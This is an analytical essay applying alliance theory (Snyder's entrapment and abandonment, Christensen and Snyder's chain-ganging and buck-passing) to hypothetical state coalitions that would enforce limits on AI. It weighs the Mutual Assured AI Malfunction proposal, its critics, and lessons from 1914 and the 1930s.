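# Fears of entrapment and abandonment in coalitions that enforce limits on AI

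## Why allies fear both being dragged into war and being left alone

An enforcement coalition is a group of states that agrees to make others keep to limits on artificial intelligence, by sanctions, sabotage or force if needed. The case for such coalitions starts from superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Other states might therefore want to stop the project early, by treaty or by the mutual threats of sabotage known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As of October 2026 no coalition has used force to enforce limits on AI, so the evidence on how one would hold together comes from older alliances and from a theory of why allies distrust each other even when they face the same threat.

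Suppose five states have agreed to stop any country that trains an AI system above a fixed size. Four of them are waiting for more intelligence on a data centre in the target state, whose programme they want to stop, when the fifth, the hawkish member, destroys it with aircraft launched from a base in a neighbouring partner, the host state. By evening the target state has announced that it holds the whole coalition responsible, and the hawkish member has asked its partners to decide by morning whether to provide air defences and a public statement of support. If they agree, they may join a war they did not choose, but if they refuse, the coalition may end, and any of them that later needs help may have to do without it.

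### Snyder's two choices

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of these two fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He called them abandonment and entrapment, terms he credited to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give expected support, which can range from staying silent in a crisis to leaving the alliance. Entrapment happens when an ally pulls a state into a war over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part. Steps that reduce one risk tend to raise the other, a trade-off known as the alliance security dilemma.

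Snyder first asked why states ally at all. He assumed that no state is aggressive but none can be sure of the others, that all are about equally strong, and that war moves too fast for anyone to find allies after it has started. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by looking after itself whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody did. So alliances form even among states that only want to be left in peace. Entrapment and abandonment arise once the alliance exists and each member has to decide how firmly to support it.

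At that point a member has to decide both whether to give its ally strong or weak support and whether to be firm or conciliatory toward the adversary.

| Choice | What it may gain | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for the ally | The ally stays loyal; other states see a reliable partner | The ally takes a harder line and may cause a war; the supporter loses leverage over it and closes off other partnerships |
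| Weak support for the ally | The ally acts with more restraint; the supporter keeps its leverage and its freedom to realign | The ally doubts the pledge and may leave; other states see an unreliable partner |
| Firmness toward the adversary | The adversary backs down; the state gains a name for resolve | The adversary feels threatened and arms or strikes |
| Conciliation toward the adversary | Tension falls and a settlement becomes possible | The adversary sees weakness and pushes harder, now and in later disputes |

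Which column of outcomes occurs depends on what the ally and the adversary want, and a government cannot be certain of either. If the four partners fully back the hawkish member, it will trust them, but it will also learn that it can bomb first and ask for support afterwards. The partners will have given away the support they could have withheld to keep it from doing so again. If they hold back, the hawkish member has a reason to be careful next time, but also a reason to act alone with even less warning.

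The coalition faces the same kind of uncertainty about the target state. A threat of joint retaliation may deter a state that meant to expand the conflict, but it may convince a state that only wanted to protect its territory and industry that the coalition intends to destroy it. The coalition will then see that state's preparations for war as proof of hostile intent. Snyder called this an insecurity spiral. An offer to compensate for the damage could stop the spiral, or it could teach the target that threats win concessions.

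The two choices also interfere with each other, because each audience can hear what the coalition tells the other. Firmness toward the target reassures the hawkish member but also emboldens it. Talks with the target restrain that member but may look to it like the first step of a betrayal. Snyder observed that a state has the most bargaining power over its ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous, but the most leverage over its adversary when the commitment is firm and explicit, so no single text can achieve both.

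Governments therefore often try to restrain the ally without alienating it and deter the opponent without provoking it, usually by saying different things to each. The four partners might warn the target in public that they stand together and tell the hawkish member in private that they will not follow it again. Snyder thought this mixture could turn out better than any consistent policy, but could also turn out worse. The messages have to be somewhat vague, so either side may misread them, and a private warning to an ally can leak to the adversary. Snyder also deliberately left domestic politics out of his model and treated each state as a single rational actor. This omission matters for coalitions of democracies, where a parliament may refuse what a prime minister has promised.

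### What makes each fear stronger

Dependence matters most in Snyder's account, and he split it into two kinds. A state is directly dependent on an ally when it needs the ally's military help. It is indirectly dependent when it has a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of the adversary's hands, whether or not the ally can do much to help. A state that needs its ally more than the ally needs it will worry about abandonment and tend to offer more in return for reassurance. Snyder's example is France before the First World War. France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on it, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more. Britain depended more on France than France did on Britain, so France strengthened that tie by getting a firmer promise from Britain.

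This leads to the usual expectation, which Peh, Park and Paik (2026) take from the literature, that weaker allies mostly fear abandonment and stronger allies mostly fear entrapment, though this is only a tendency. During the Cold War, the European members of NATO relied on American forces for their defence, while the United States relied on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. But even an indirect interest can limit a strong state's choices. If everyone knows that it needs to keep a small partner, its threats to leave are not very credible. In an AI coalition, a small state that made a component no other member could supply might have similar leverage over much larger states.

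The second influence is how far the allies share a quarrel with the adversary. If they want the same thing from it, neither has much reason to desert the other, and any war would be about something both care about. Coalition members might agree entirely about the danger of superintelligence and still disagree about the target country. One member may have a border dispute with that country, while another sends it a fifth of its exports. Their partners would suspect the first of using the AI agreement to pursue its border dispute and the second of being reluctant to enforce the agreement.

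A vague pledge also feeds an ally's fear of abandonment because it leaves support uncertain, while a detailed one lets the ally count on support and take more risks. Treaty drafters often look for something in between. Article 5 of the NATO treaty, whose defence pledge Rubin (2026) quotes in *High, Dry and Allied*, obliges members to assist an ally under attack but lets each member decide how much help to give, by taking "such action as it deems necessary".

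A government that stayed silent in the last crisis has given its ally reason to doubt it, and may feel obliged to offer more in the next one than the stakes justify. The hawkish member in the hypothetical case may have resorted to bombing partly because its partners did nothing about an earlier breach.

Snyder thought the dilemma was worse in a world of many comparable powers than in a world of two blocs. Among many powers, an ally can change sides and shift the balance by leaving, so every disagreement carries a risk of abandonment. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the decade before 1914, understood that closer ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany. In a two-bloc world, the smaller allies have nowhere else to go, and a superpower can survive the loss of any one of them. Snyder used this to explain why NATO's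 members quarrelled so openly in the early 1980s, when they ran little risk of abandonment. His later book, *Alliance politics*, extended the theory and examined twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

It is unclear which of these situations an AI coalition would face. If two countries lead in AI and all others must choose between them, the coalition would resemble a Cold War bloc. If middle powers can buy chips, models and protection from either side, they can credibly threaten to leave, and Snyder's harder case applies.

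### Entrapment, entanglement and emboldenment

Writers on alliances often use "entrapment" and "entanglement" interchangeably, but Tongfi Kim separated them in a 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. Entanglement is the wider term and means that an alliance draws a state into a conflict it would otherwise have stayed out of, whoever started it. A state that backs an ally for its own reasons is not entangled. Entrapment is the kind of entanglement in which an ally's own hawkish behaviour drags its partner into war, as the political scientist Jennifer Lind summarises the distinction in *Article Review 52* (2016) for the scholarly network H-Diplo. Suppose a coalition that enforces limits on AI has one hawkish member. If the target state attacked that member without provocation and the others fought only because they had pledged to, that would be entanglement. It would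 be entrapment if they went to war because the hawkish member had bombed a data centre without asking them.

Entrapment can begin with emboldenment, when an ally takes greater risks because it expects its partners to back it. Economists call this moral hazard; a driver with full insurance, for example, may take less care. Benson (2012), in *Time Consistency and Entrapment*, applies the term to alliances because a pledge of military help shields the ally from the consequences of its own aggression. Emboldenment does not always lead to entrapment, since the ally's gamble may succeed without a war or its partners may decline to follow.

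Entrapment can also be deliberate. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, describes a weak state that knows its protector does not want to fight and sets out to change that. He suggests distinguishing this strategy from emboldenment by asking whether the weaker state expected a refusal and worked to overcome it, or assumed that help would come automatically. A clear private warning might stop an ally that has misjudged its partners, but a scheming ally would learn nothing new from it.

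Onea also describes a reverse case, in which the stronger state drags its weaker partners into a conflict. They go along because they hope for rewards or fear punishment, and he cites the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and NATO's intervention in Kosovo as examples. This case is easy to overlook because most of the literature is about small allies with reckless leaders. In an AI coalition, the member most ready to strike could well be the most powerful one, since it would have the weapons to strike and the most to lose from a rival's superintelligence.

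### How often allies entrap each other

Kim found it hard to identify clear cases of entrapment, and attributed much of this to how carefully states write their treaties. The largest count comes from Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*. As Lind describes it, he examined all 188 militarised disputes between states in which the United States took part from 1948, when by his account it signed its first peacetime alliance, to 2010, looking for signs that an alliance had drawn it in. He found some evidence in 18 disputes, which belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He attributed the other 170 to American interests.

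Beckley doubted even the five cases. In each, he found some combination of other American motives, careful limits on support, and allies who urged Washington not to escalate. He also counted at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the country broke a commitment or held an ally back from attacking someone else. In many conflicts, American leaders pressed reluctant allies to join.

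The 18 suspicious cases are just under a tenth of the 188 disputes, but Lind points out that they include Vietnam, a large exception for a theory of alliances. She also criticizes the coding. Beckley counted a conflict as entanglement only if an alliance led the United States to act against its national interest. But leaders may come to see preserving alliances as a national interest in itself, and this definition then excludes a war fought to impress allies. Lind cites Korea, which Beckley coded as free of entanglement, even though the National Security Council argued in 1950 that failing to resist the North Korean invasion would gravely damage American efforts to maintain alliances. She thinks Beckley should have examined some of the other 170 cases as closely as he examined the 18.

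A later review for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took a middle position. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) concluded that entanglement had contributed to American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. Priebe and colleagues agreed with Kim and Beckley about entrapment, and knew of no case in which scholars had shown the United States fighting to defend a partner that the American commitment had emboldened. The disagreement is therefore mostly about entanglement, and the narrower claim that reckless allies have seldom dragged the United States into war has held up well.

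Onea offers a counterexample to the simple rule that vague pledges protect against entrapment. In 1853 Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans could not resist alone, and Britain did not at first intend to fight for them. By Onea's account, they deliberately put themselves in danger of defeat and, step by step, made it politically harder for British ministers to back out. Britain intervened in January 1854 with no treaty requiring it to, and signed a formal alliance only in March. Onea thinks this tactic works best when the weaker state matters in a contest between great powers and the tie is informal, so that there is no agreed point at which support ends. He acknowledges that this is one case, but an enforcement coalition that relied on private understandings would have the same informality he warns about.

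The numbers may be low because allies fear entrapment and take precautions against it. Beckley himself credits loopholes in treaties, a spread of allies with offsetting demands, and a willingness to shirk burdensome commitments. Priebe and colleagues report that the United States did ally with states it thought might entrap it, but attached conditions to limit the danger. Russia used such a condition in 2020, when it declined to help Armenia against Azerbaijan, saying that its treaty covered Armenian territory but not Nagorno-Karabakh, where the fighting was. We cannot tell from Beckley's data how much these precautions achieve. Lind notes that a list of disputes the United States entered leaves out every war of an ally that it avoided, and the precautions would have worked in those cases.

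This reading seems better, and it makes the historical record less reassuring for an AI coalition. The standard precaution is to promise help to an ally that is attacked, but not to one that attacks first. An enforcement coalition exists partly to threaten attacks, so its members could not rely on that exception to stay out of a war. They would need a different limit on their commitment, such as a requirement that they consent to each strike in advance. The evidence is also mainly American, and much of it comes from the decades of two rival blocs, in which Snyder expected the dilemma to be mild. We can learn little from it about a host state whose runways the hawkish member has just used.

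### Hedging, veto and defection

Members that fear either outcome have three main ways to respond, all of which appear in the historical cases. One is hedging, which means keeping up ties with the target while staying in the coalition. The host state might continue trading with the target and privately promise to allow no more raids from its territory. That gives the target less reason to retaliate against the host, and keeps a line of communication open if the coalition falls apart. But the host's partners may see these contacts and conclude that it is already preparing to leave.

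A veto is a member's power to block joint action, either through a formal vote or through control of something the operation needs, such as an airfield, an overflight permit or intelligence. It is the most direct protection against entrapment, but it makes a hawkish member fear being blocked, and that member may strike alone rather than risk a refusal. A coalition in which every member holds a veto may also fail to deter, if the target can find one government willing to use it.

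Defection means breaking a coalition commitment or leaving the coalition. France did not assist its ally Russia in the war of 1904–05, and a member of an AI coalition might likewise refuse to impose agreed sanctions, or might withdraw after the first retaliation. States may defect because they fear entrapment, but some stay out because they expect others to take on the burden of stopping the threat, which scholars call buck-passing. The opposite failure is chain-ganging, in which a state follows its ally into war because the ally's defeat would leave it exposed.

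Rubin proposes a test for when defection is justified, written mainly with defence pacts in mind. A state may break its pledge if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon, and if it cannot reduce that danger by telling the ally its concerns. The four partners in the invented case have plenty of evidence for the first condition, but their case for the second is weaker. Unless they told the hawkish member before the strike where their support would end, they can hardly claim that telling it would have made no difference.

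## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the danger it poses to allies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) describes how rival states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but it contains very little about allies. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

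### Why states would attack a rival's project

A rival that kept control of a superintelligence could develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Some might locate hidden nuclear submarines or shoot down every incoming missile, in which case nuclear deterrence would no longer protect other states. If the rival lost control of the system, other states would be in danger too. Either outcome threatens their survival, so their governments do not need to know which is more likely.

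Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close, so a rival would want to attack early. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered a similar attack to cripple China's nuclear programme.

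Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that MAIM is the default and depends only on states recognising their position, not on a treaty.

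The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating counterattack. But under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply to critics, calls this preemption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Allies usually guard against entrapment by promising help only to members that someone else attacks, and a plan to strike first weakens that safeguard.

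### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps that a state could take against a rival's project. The last column here adds what each step would involve for the attacker's partners, which they do not discuss.

| Step | Examples in the proposal | What it could mean for a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages; getting into their devices and buildings | It may share the intelligence, and the blame if the target finds the spies |
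| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned; degrading training runs; making chips fail more often | It may learn of the operation only when the target retaliates |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code; disabling data centres or their power plants | Its networks may carry the attack or suffer the response |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | The attacker may ask for bases, airspace and air defences |
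| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening assets unrelated to AI | Its ports, cities and forces may become targets |

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and denies advocating attacks on other countries' facilities. It claims only to describe incentives that already exist, much as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence. But it also recommends ways to make the standoff more stable. It suggests that states explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. It also suggests developing better cyber weapons so that states have less need to bomb anything, although it is unclear from the record of sabotage in Iran how far covert methods limit escalation.

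Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and to avoid fortifying them, since a rival could take fortification as a sign of a coming bid for dominance. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. They call for inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running ordinary consumer services. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would protect trade secrets.

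These measures could help partners as well. An attack on data centres in remote areas would kill fewer of the host state's citizens, and a published escalation ladder would give partners some idea of what the hawkish member might do. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain who in a coalition would decide to move from one step to the next.

### What the proposal leaves open about allies

The chapter on deterrence discusses states, rivals and superpowers. Allies come up briefly in connection with export controls, where they warn each other about suspicious shipments. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

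That remark implies that a state's allies might oppose its own AI project, as well as help it stop other states' projects. If the danger comes from any state that might lose control of its AI, the argument for sabotage also applies to allies. A government that suspected its partners of thinking this way might hide its AI programme from them and share less of the intelligence that a joint defence needs.

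The proposal also does not settle whether a member must consult its partners before it sabotages a project or only inform them afterwards, or whether it may use their territory and networks. Most importantly, it does not settle what the partners would owe a member that acted alone and then suffered retaliation.

### How one member's strike could reach its partners

Suppose the hawkish member destroys a data centre in the target state with missiles. The target state may want to respond in kind, but the hawkish member's data centres may be far away and behind good air defences. A partner may have sites that are easier to hit, such as the airfield used for the raid or a data centre that a company from the hawkish member operates on the partner's soil. By destroying that data centre, the target state could slow the hawkish member's AI work and still claim that its response was proportionate.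 Iran has already attacked data centres in the Gulf during a war. The partner would suffer the damage although another government decided to launch the raid, and it would then need air defences from other partners that might have opposed the raid and want to stay out of the conflict that followed.

A treaty could also draw in partners that the target had left alone. Once the target fires on the hawkish member, that member can claim to be the victim of an armed attack and ask for help. Its partners could answer that it struck first, but they may not know this if it used covert sabotage. They would see missiles landing on an ally for no visible reason, while the target alleged months of sabotage and the ally denied it. They would have to judge who started the conflict using evidence held by the two governments with the most reason to mislead them.

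Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. If a coalition accepted this legal claim, its members' obligations could widen, because they could no longer rely on the usual exception for allies that attack first. The target's training run would count as the first attack, so a member that bombed it could demand support from the beginning.

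The target might also treat the whole coalition as one actor. A coalition that wants to deter will announce that its members share intelligence and stand together. If the target believes this, it has little reason to spare a member that objected in private. It also may not know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is. That is a fair answer about deterrence, but it does not help the partners once deterrence has failed. A target that cannot identify the saboteur may retaliate against the member it already distrusts or the one it can reach most easily.

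### The dispute over escalation

Most critics of MAIM have asked whether sabotage would restrain a rival or start a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later broke the argument into separate claims that are easier to test. It takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state considering sabotage. For the argument to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and it must respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. The United States must then back down rather than risk a world war.

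Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent, and of each of the others at about 60 per cent if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that the whole argument describes what will happen. The same figures, which are Delaney's personal judgements, imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down, though he does not calculate this himself. Both countries' allies have most reason to fear this outcome. The 17 per cent does not include attacks that fail to cause much delay but provoke retaliation anyway.

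Like Delaney, the other critics write mainly about rival powers, so applying their objections to partners extends their work. On Delaney's first claim, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily let one state dominate. Progress might be gradual enough for rivals to keep up, spies might steal the leading models, and states might protect their nuclear weapons well enough to keep a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that very fast progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control, and it would then gain no lasting dominance. This would hardly reassure a frightened neighbour, because the case for MAIM treats a possible loss of control as itself a reason to attack.

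An enforcement coalition would need several governments to agree, at about the same time, that a rival's AI progress justified a strike, although each would have only a partial view of that progress. The government most convinced of the danger would probably push hardest to act. Its partners might consider the same evidence speculative and feel entrapped by a strike that it believed had saved them.

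#### Would a frightened state really strike?

The most recent doubts about Delaney's second claim come from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026). The three risks are that a rival wins the race, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless, and cite in support a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND.

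They do not rule out a strike, however. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do the same if it could plainly see a rival's AI improving itself. They also warn that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney adds that if fighting had already begun there, attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish. A war involving partners could therefore be a cause of sabotage as well as a result of it.

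It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions that helped nuclear deterrence work. They judge four to be missing: a clear line that triggers a response, visible preparations, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. For the other three, they are unsure whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under human control. Without a clear line, a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

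Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison because the conditions suit a system of retaliation, and MAIM is a system of preemption. They say that a recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence does not need an exact one. For example, American generals have suggested, without ever specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

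This is a good argument about adversaries, who may stay well back from a line they cannot locate, but the same vagueness would cause trouble inside a coalition. Partners who do not know where the line is cannot tell whether a strike falls within the agreement, so they have no clear grounds for refusing to support it. The hawkish member could always say that the target had gone too far. An enforcement coalition might therefore want one precise line that only its members know, and accept the risk of a leak.

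#### Would the target back down?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, raised an early objection in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so the threat gives a determined government little reason to stop. It may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less money for research. They add that if the rival fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, others would have clear evidence of hostile intent and could consider stronger measures.

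The reply makes a good case that sabotage can slow a rival. It is less convincing as a reason to expect peace, because a rival that fortifies itself has not given in, and the next steps in escalation are physical attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI systems became good at fixing security flaws and guarding data centres, hacking and covert sabotage might stop working, and deterrence would depend on missiles. A state might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there. If the milder methods failed, the first help a state requested from its partners would be the use of an airbase.

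The target could also try to deter the saboteurs. In 2018, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If a target adopted such a policy toward a coalition, its nuclear-armed members would have some protection of their own, but the other members would depend on them for protection.

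Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that any race to superintelligence would carry the same risk of a mistaken attack. They argue that MAIM would reduce this risk by adding communication and inspections to a rivalry that would exist anyway. The argument works if the alternative is an uncontrolled race between two powers. It is weaker for a smaller partner with no large AI programme, because that partner could stay out of such a race but would become a target if it joined a coalition that planned attacks.

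Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest discouraging conflict by making the network of companies and facilities behind American AI more resilient. Allies would have less reason to fear entrapment under such policies, since nobody would need their airfields for a first strike. But MAIM requires each side to leave its data centres exposed, so a coalition whose members followed both approaches would send the target contradictory signals.

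### When several states can each start the sabotage

Delaney's model has one potential saboteur, but an enforcement coalition would have several, and others might act outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival considers the risk unacceptable. They think this expectation stabilises relations between rivals without long treaty negotiations. But if each member can strike alone, the member that finds the evidence most alarming decides for the whole coalition.

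Suppose each state able to carry out sabotage has a one-in-ten chance of doing so during a crisis, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one acts is then 19 per cent with two such states and 41 per cent with five. Real governments would not decide independently. Shared intelligence might alarm all of them at once, or each might wait for another to take the risk (buck-passing). But adding a cautious state to the coalition does not cancel out a reckless one unless the cautious state can stop it.

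The states would also have different methods available. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that deterrence could become unstable even if only some states lacked effective cyber weapons, since those states might see few other ways to survive. A coalition member with weak cyber capabilities but good missiles might therefore start with missile strikes while its partners were still spying.

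The target would find it hard to tell how far the coalition had escalated if its members acted separately. If one member corrupted a training run in March and another disabled a power plant in April, the target might see a single, escalating campaign, although neither member knew about the other's operation. It might then retaliate because it expected a worse attack. The members could avoid this by telling each other about their operations, but every government that knew of a covert attack could leak it and would find it harder to deny responsibility.

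Several saboteurs would also make it harder to offer the target a settlement. A threat works only if the target believes it can avoid an attack by complying. A single potential attacker can promise this itself, but if there are five, four may accept an inspection report and the fifth may strike anyway, so the target can't rely on the four's assurances unless they can restrain the fifth. A target that expects an attack whatever it does has good reason to race ahead and hide its work.

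Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch for AI projects, which could let coalition members decide together whether to disable one, but they do not describe who would control it. If any member could use the switch alone, the most fearful government would still decide for the rest, though with less destruction than a missile would cause. If every member had to agree, any one could block its use, and the hawkish member would have a reason to keep its missiles ready.

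## July 1914 and the 1930s, and what changes if AI is thought decisive

When one member of a coalition starts a war, its partners can follow it or leave the fighting to others. Europe's great powers followed their allies in 1914 and held back in the late 1930s, although both times Germany threatened to dominate the continent. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to explain the difference. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who set out the alliance security dilemma.)

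Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to two opposite mistakes: following an ally into war (chain-ganging), as in 1914, and leaving others to stop a threat (buck-passing), as in the 1930s. But he did not explain when to expect each one. Christensen and Snyder started from his argument and objected that a theory can't explain a policy if it fits the opposite policy equally well.

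Both mistakes depend on allies being roughly equal in strength. The defeat of one would then cripple the other, so neither can credibly threaten to sit out a war that its ally starts. A superpower can make that threat to a small ally because it would survive the loss. But equality also lets a state pass the buck, since a neighbour of similar strength might stop the aggressor without help.

According to Christensen and Snyder, the choice between the two then depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If they think attack is easy, they expect an ally to fall within weeks unless help comes at once, so they promise support in advance and with few conditions. If they think defence is easy, they expect the ally to hold out and the aggressor to exhaust itself, so they can wait.

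### Following allies into war in 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support a week later, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia at the end of July. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain declared war on Germany after German troops invaded Belgium.

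Germany's war plan did much to turn a Balkan war into a European one. An earlier plan had called for a limited attack on Russia and a defence against France, which might have confined the war to the east. But Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed its replacement, thought the French would overrun those defences, and wanted to defeat France before Russia finished mobilising. Under his plan, any war with Russia would begin with an attack on France. The plan also left so few German troops in the east that Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army.

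France had given Russia only lukewarm support in a dispute over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia had been just as lukewarm when France confronted Germany over Morocco in 1911. French leaders now thought war with Germany almost inevitable, and they worried more about losing Russia than about fighting for Russian interests in the Balkans. Some officials even wanted the war to start there, because Russia would be certain to take part. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in 1912, the French war minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak.

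Russia is the best evidence for the theory because it could have passed the buck. Its generals expected Germany to attack France first, and some Russians wanted to wait until the two had worn each other out. As late as 1910, Russian staff officers resisted French requests for an early offensive. They changed their minds once they believed that France might collapse within weeks and make a separate peace, leaving Germany free to turn on Russia. So in August 1914 the Russian army invaded East Prussia before it was ready. The invasion drew two German army corps away from the west, which may have helped France slightly, but Russia lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

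Britain, protected by the Channel and its navy, instead kept its commitments vague until the last moment and planned to send only about four divisions, hoping France and Russia would do most of the fighting. It gave up this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion.

### Leaving Germany to others in the 1930s

In September 1938 Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. The Czechs had 34 divisions behind strong fortifications, and Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat them. That would have left eight German divisions to face the French, who would have had a seven-to-one advantage, and the German defensive line was only 5 per cent complete. But Britain offered no help, France would not fight without it, and at Munich the two governments let Hitler take the Czech borderlands. When France did declare war a year later, over Poland, Germany had 35 divisions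 available in the west and its line had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283.

Christensen and Snyder attribute this reversal to Britain. In 1939 it guaranteed Poland's independence and began to enlarge its army, so French leaders could expect substantial British help about six months into a war. They believed the two countries together could hold Germany off, as they had in 1914–18. France had also chosen not to extend the Maginot Line, its chain of frontier fortresses, along the Belgian border to the sea. A complete line might have encouraged Britain to leave the defence of western Europe to France.

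Stalin left more of the burden to others than either of them. He thought France and Britain could resist Germany without Soviet help, and that even if Germany won, the war would leave it weaker than the Soviet Union. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, when France fell in 1940 Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

Leaders expected war to favour the attacker in 1914 and the defender in the 1930s, and they were almost exactly wrong both times. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, and by 1940 tanks and aircraft had given the attacker much better chances. Leaders had based their expectations on past wars. The wars before 1914 had usually been short, and the First World War had been long and static. A coalition that enforces limits on AI would have no previous superintelligence to learn from, and its members could be just as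 wrong about how decisive one would be.

### Did alliances drag states into the First World War?

Some evidence suggests that leaders chose a policy first and found the military argument for it afterwards. During the Munich crisis the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking Germany's western defences would be long and bloody, but he told the British prime minister that a joint attack would certainly succeed. Christensen and Snyder admit that the French often used estimates like these to justify passing the buck. They still think the policy rested on a real belief in the strength of defence, because a government that only wanted to avoid casualties would not have guaranteed Poland and made itself Hitler's next target.

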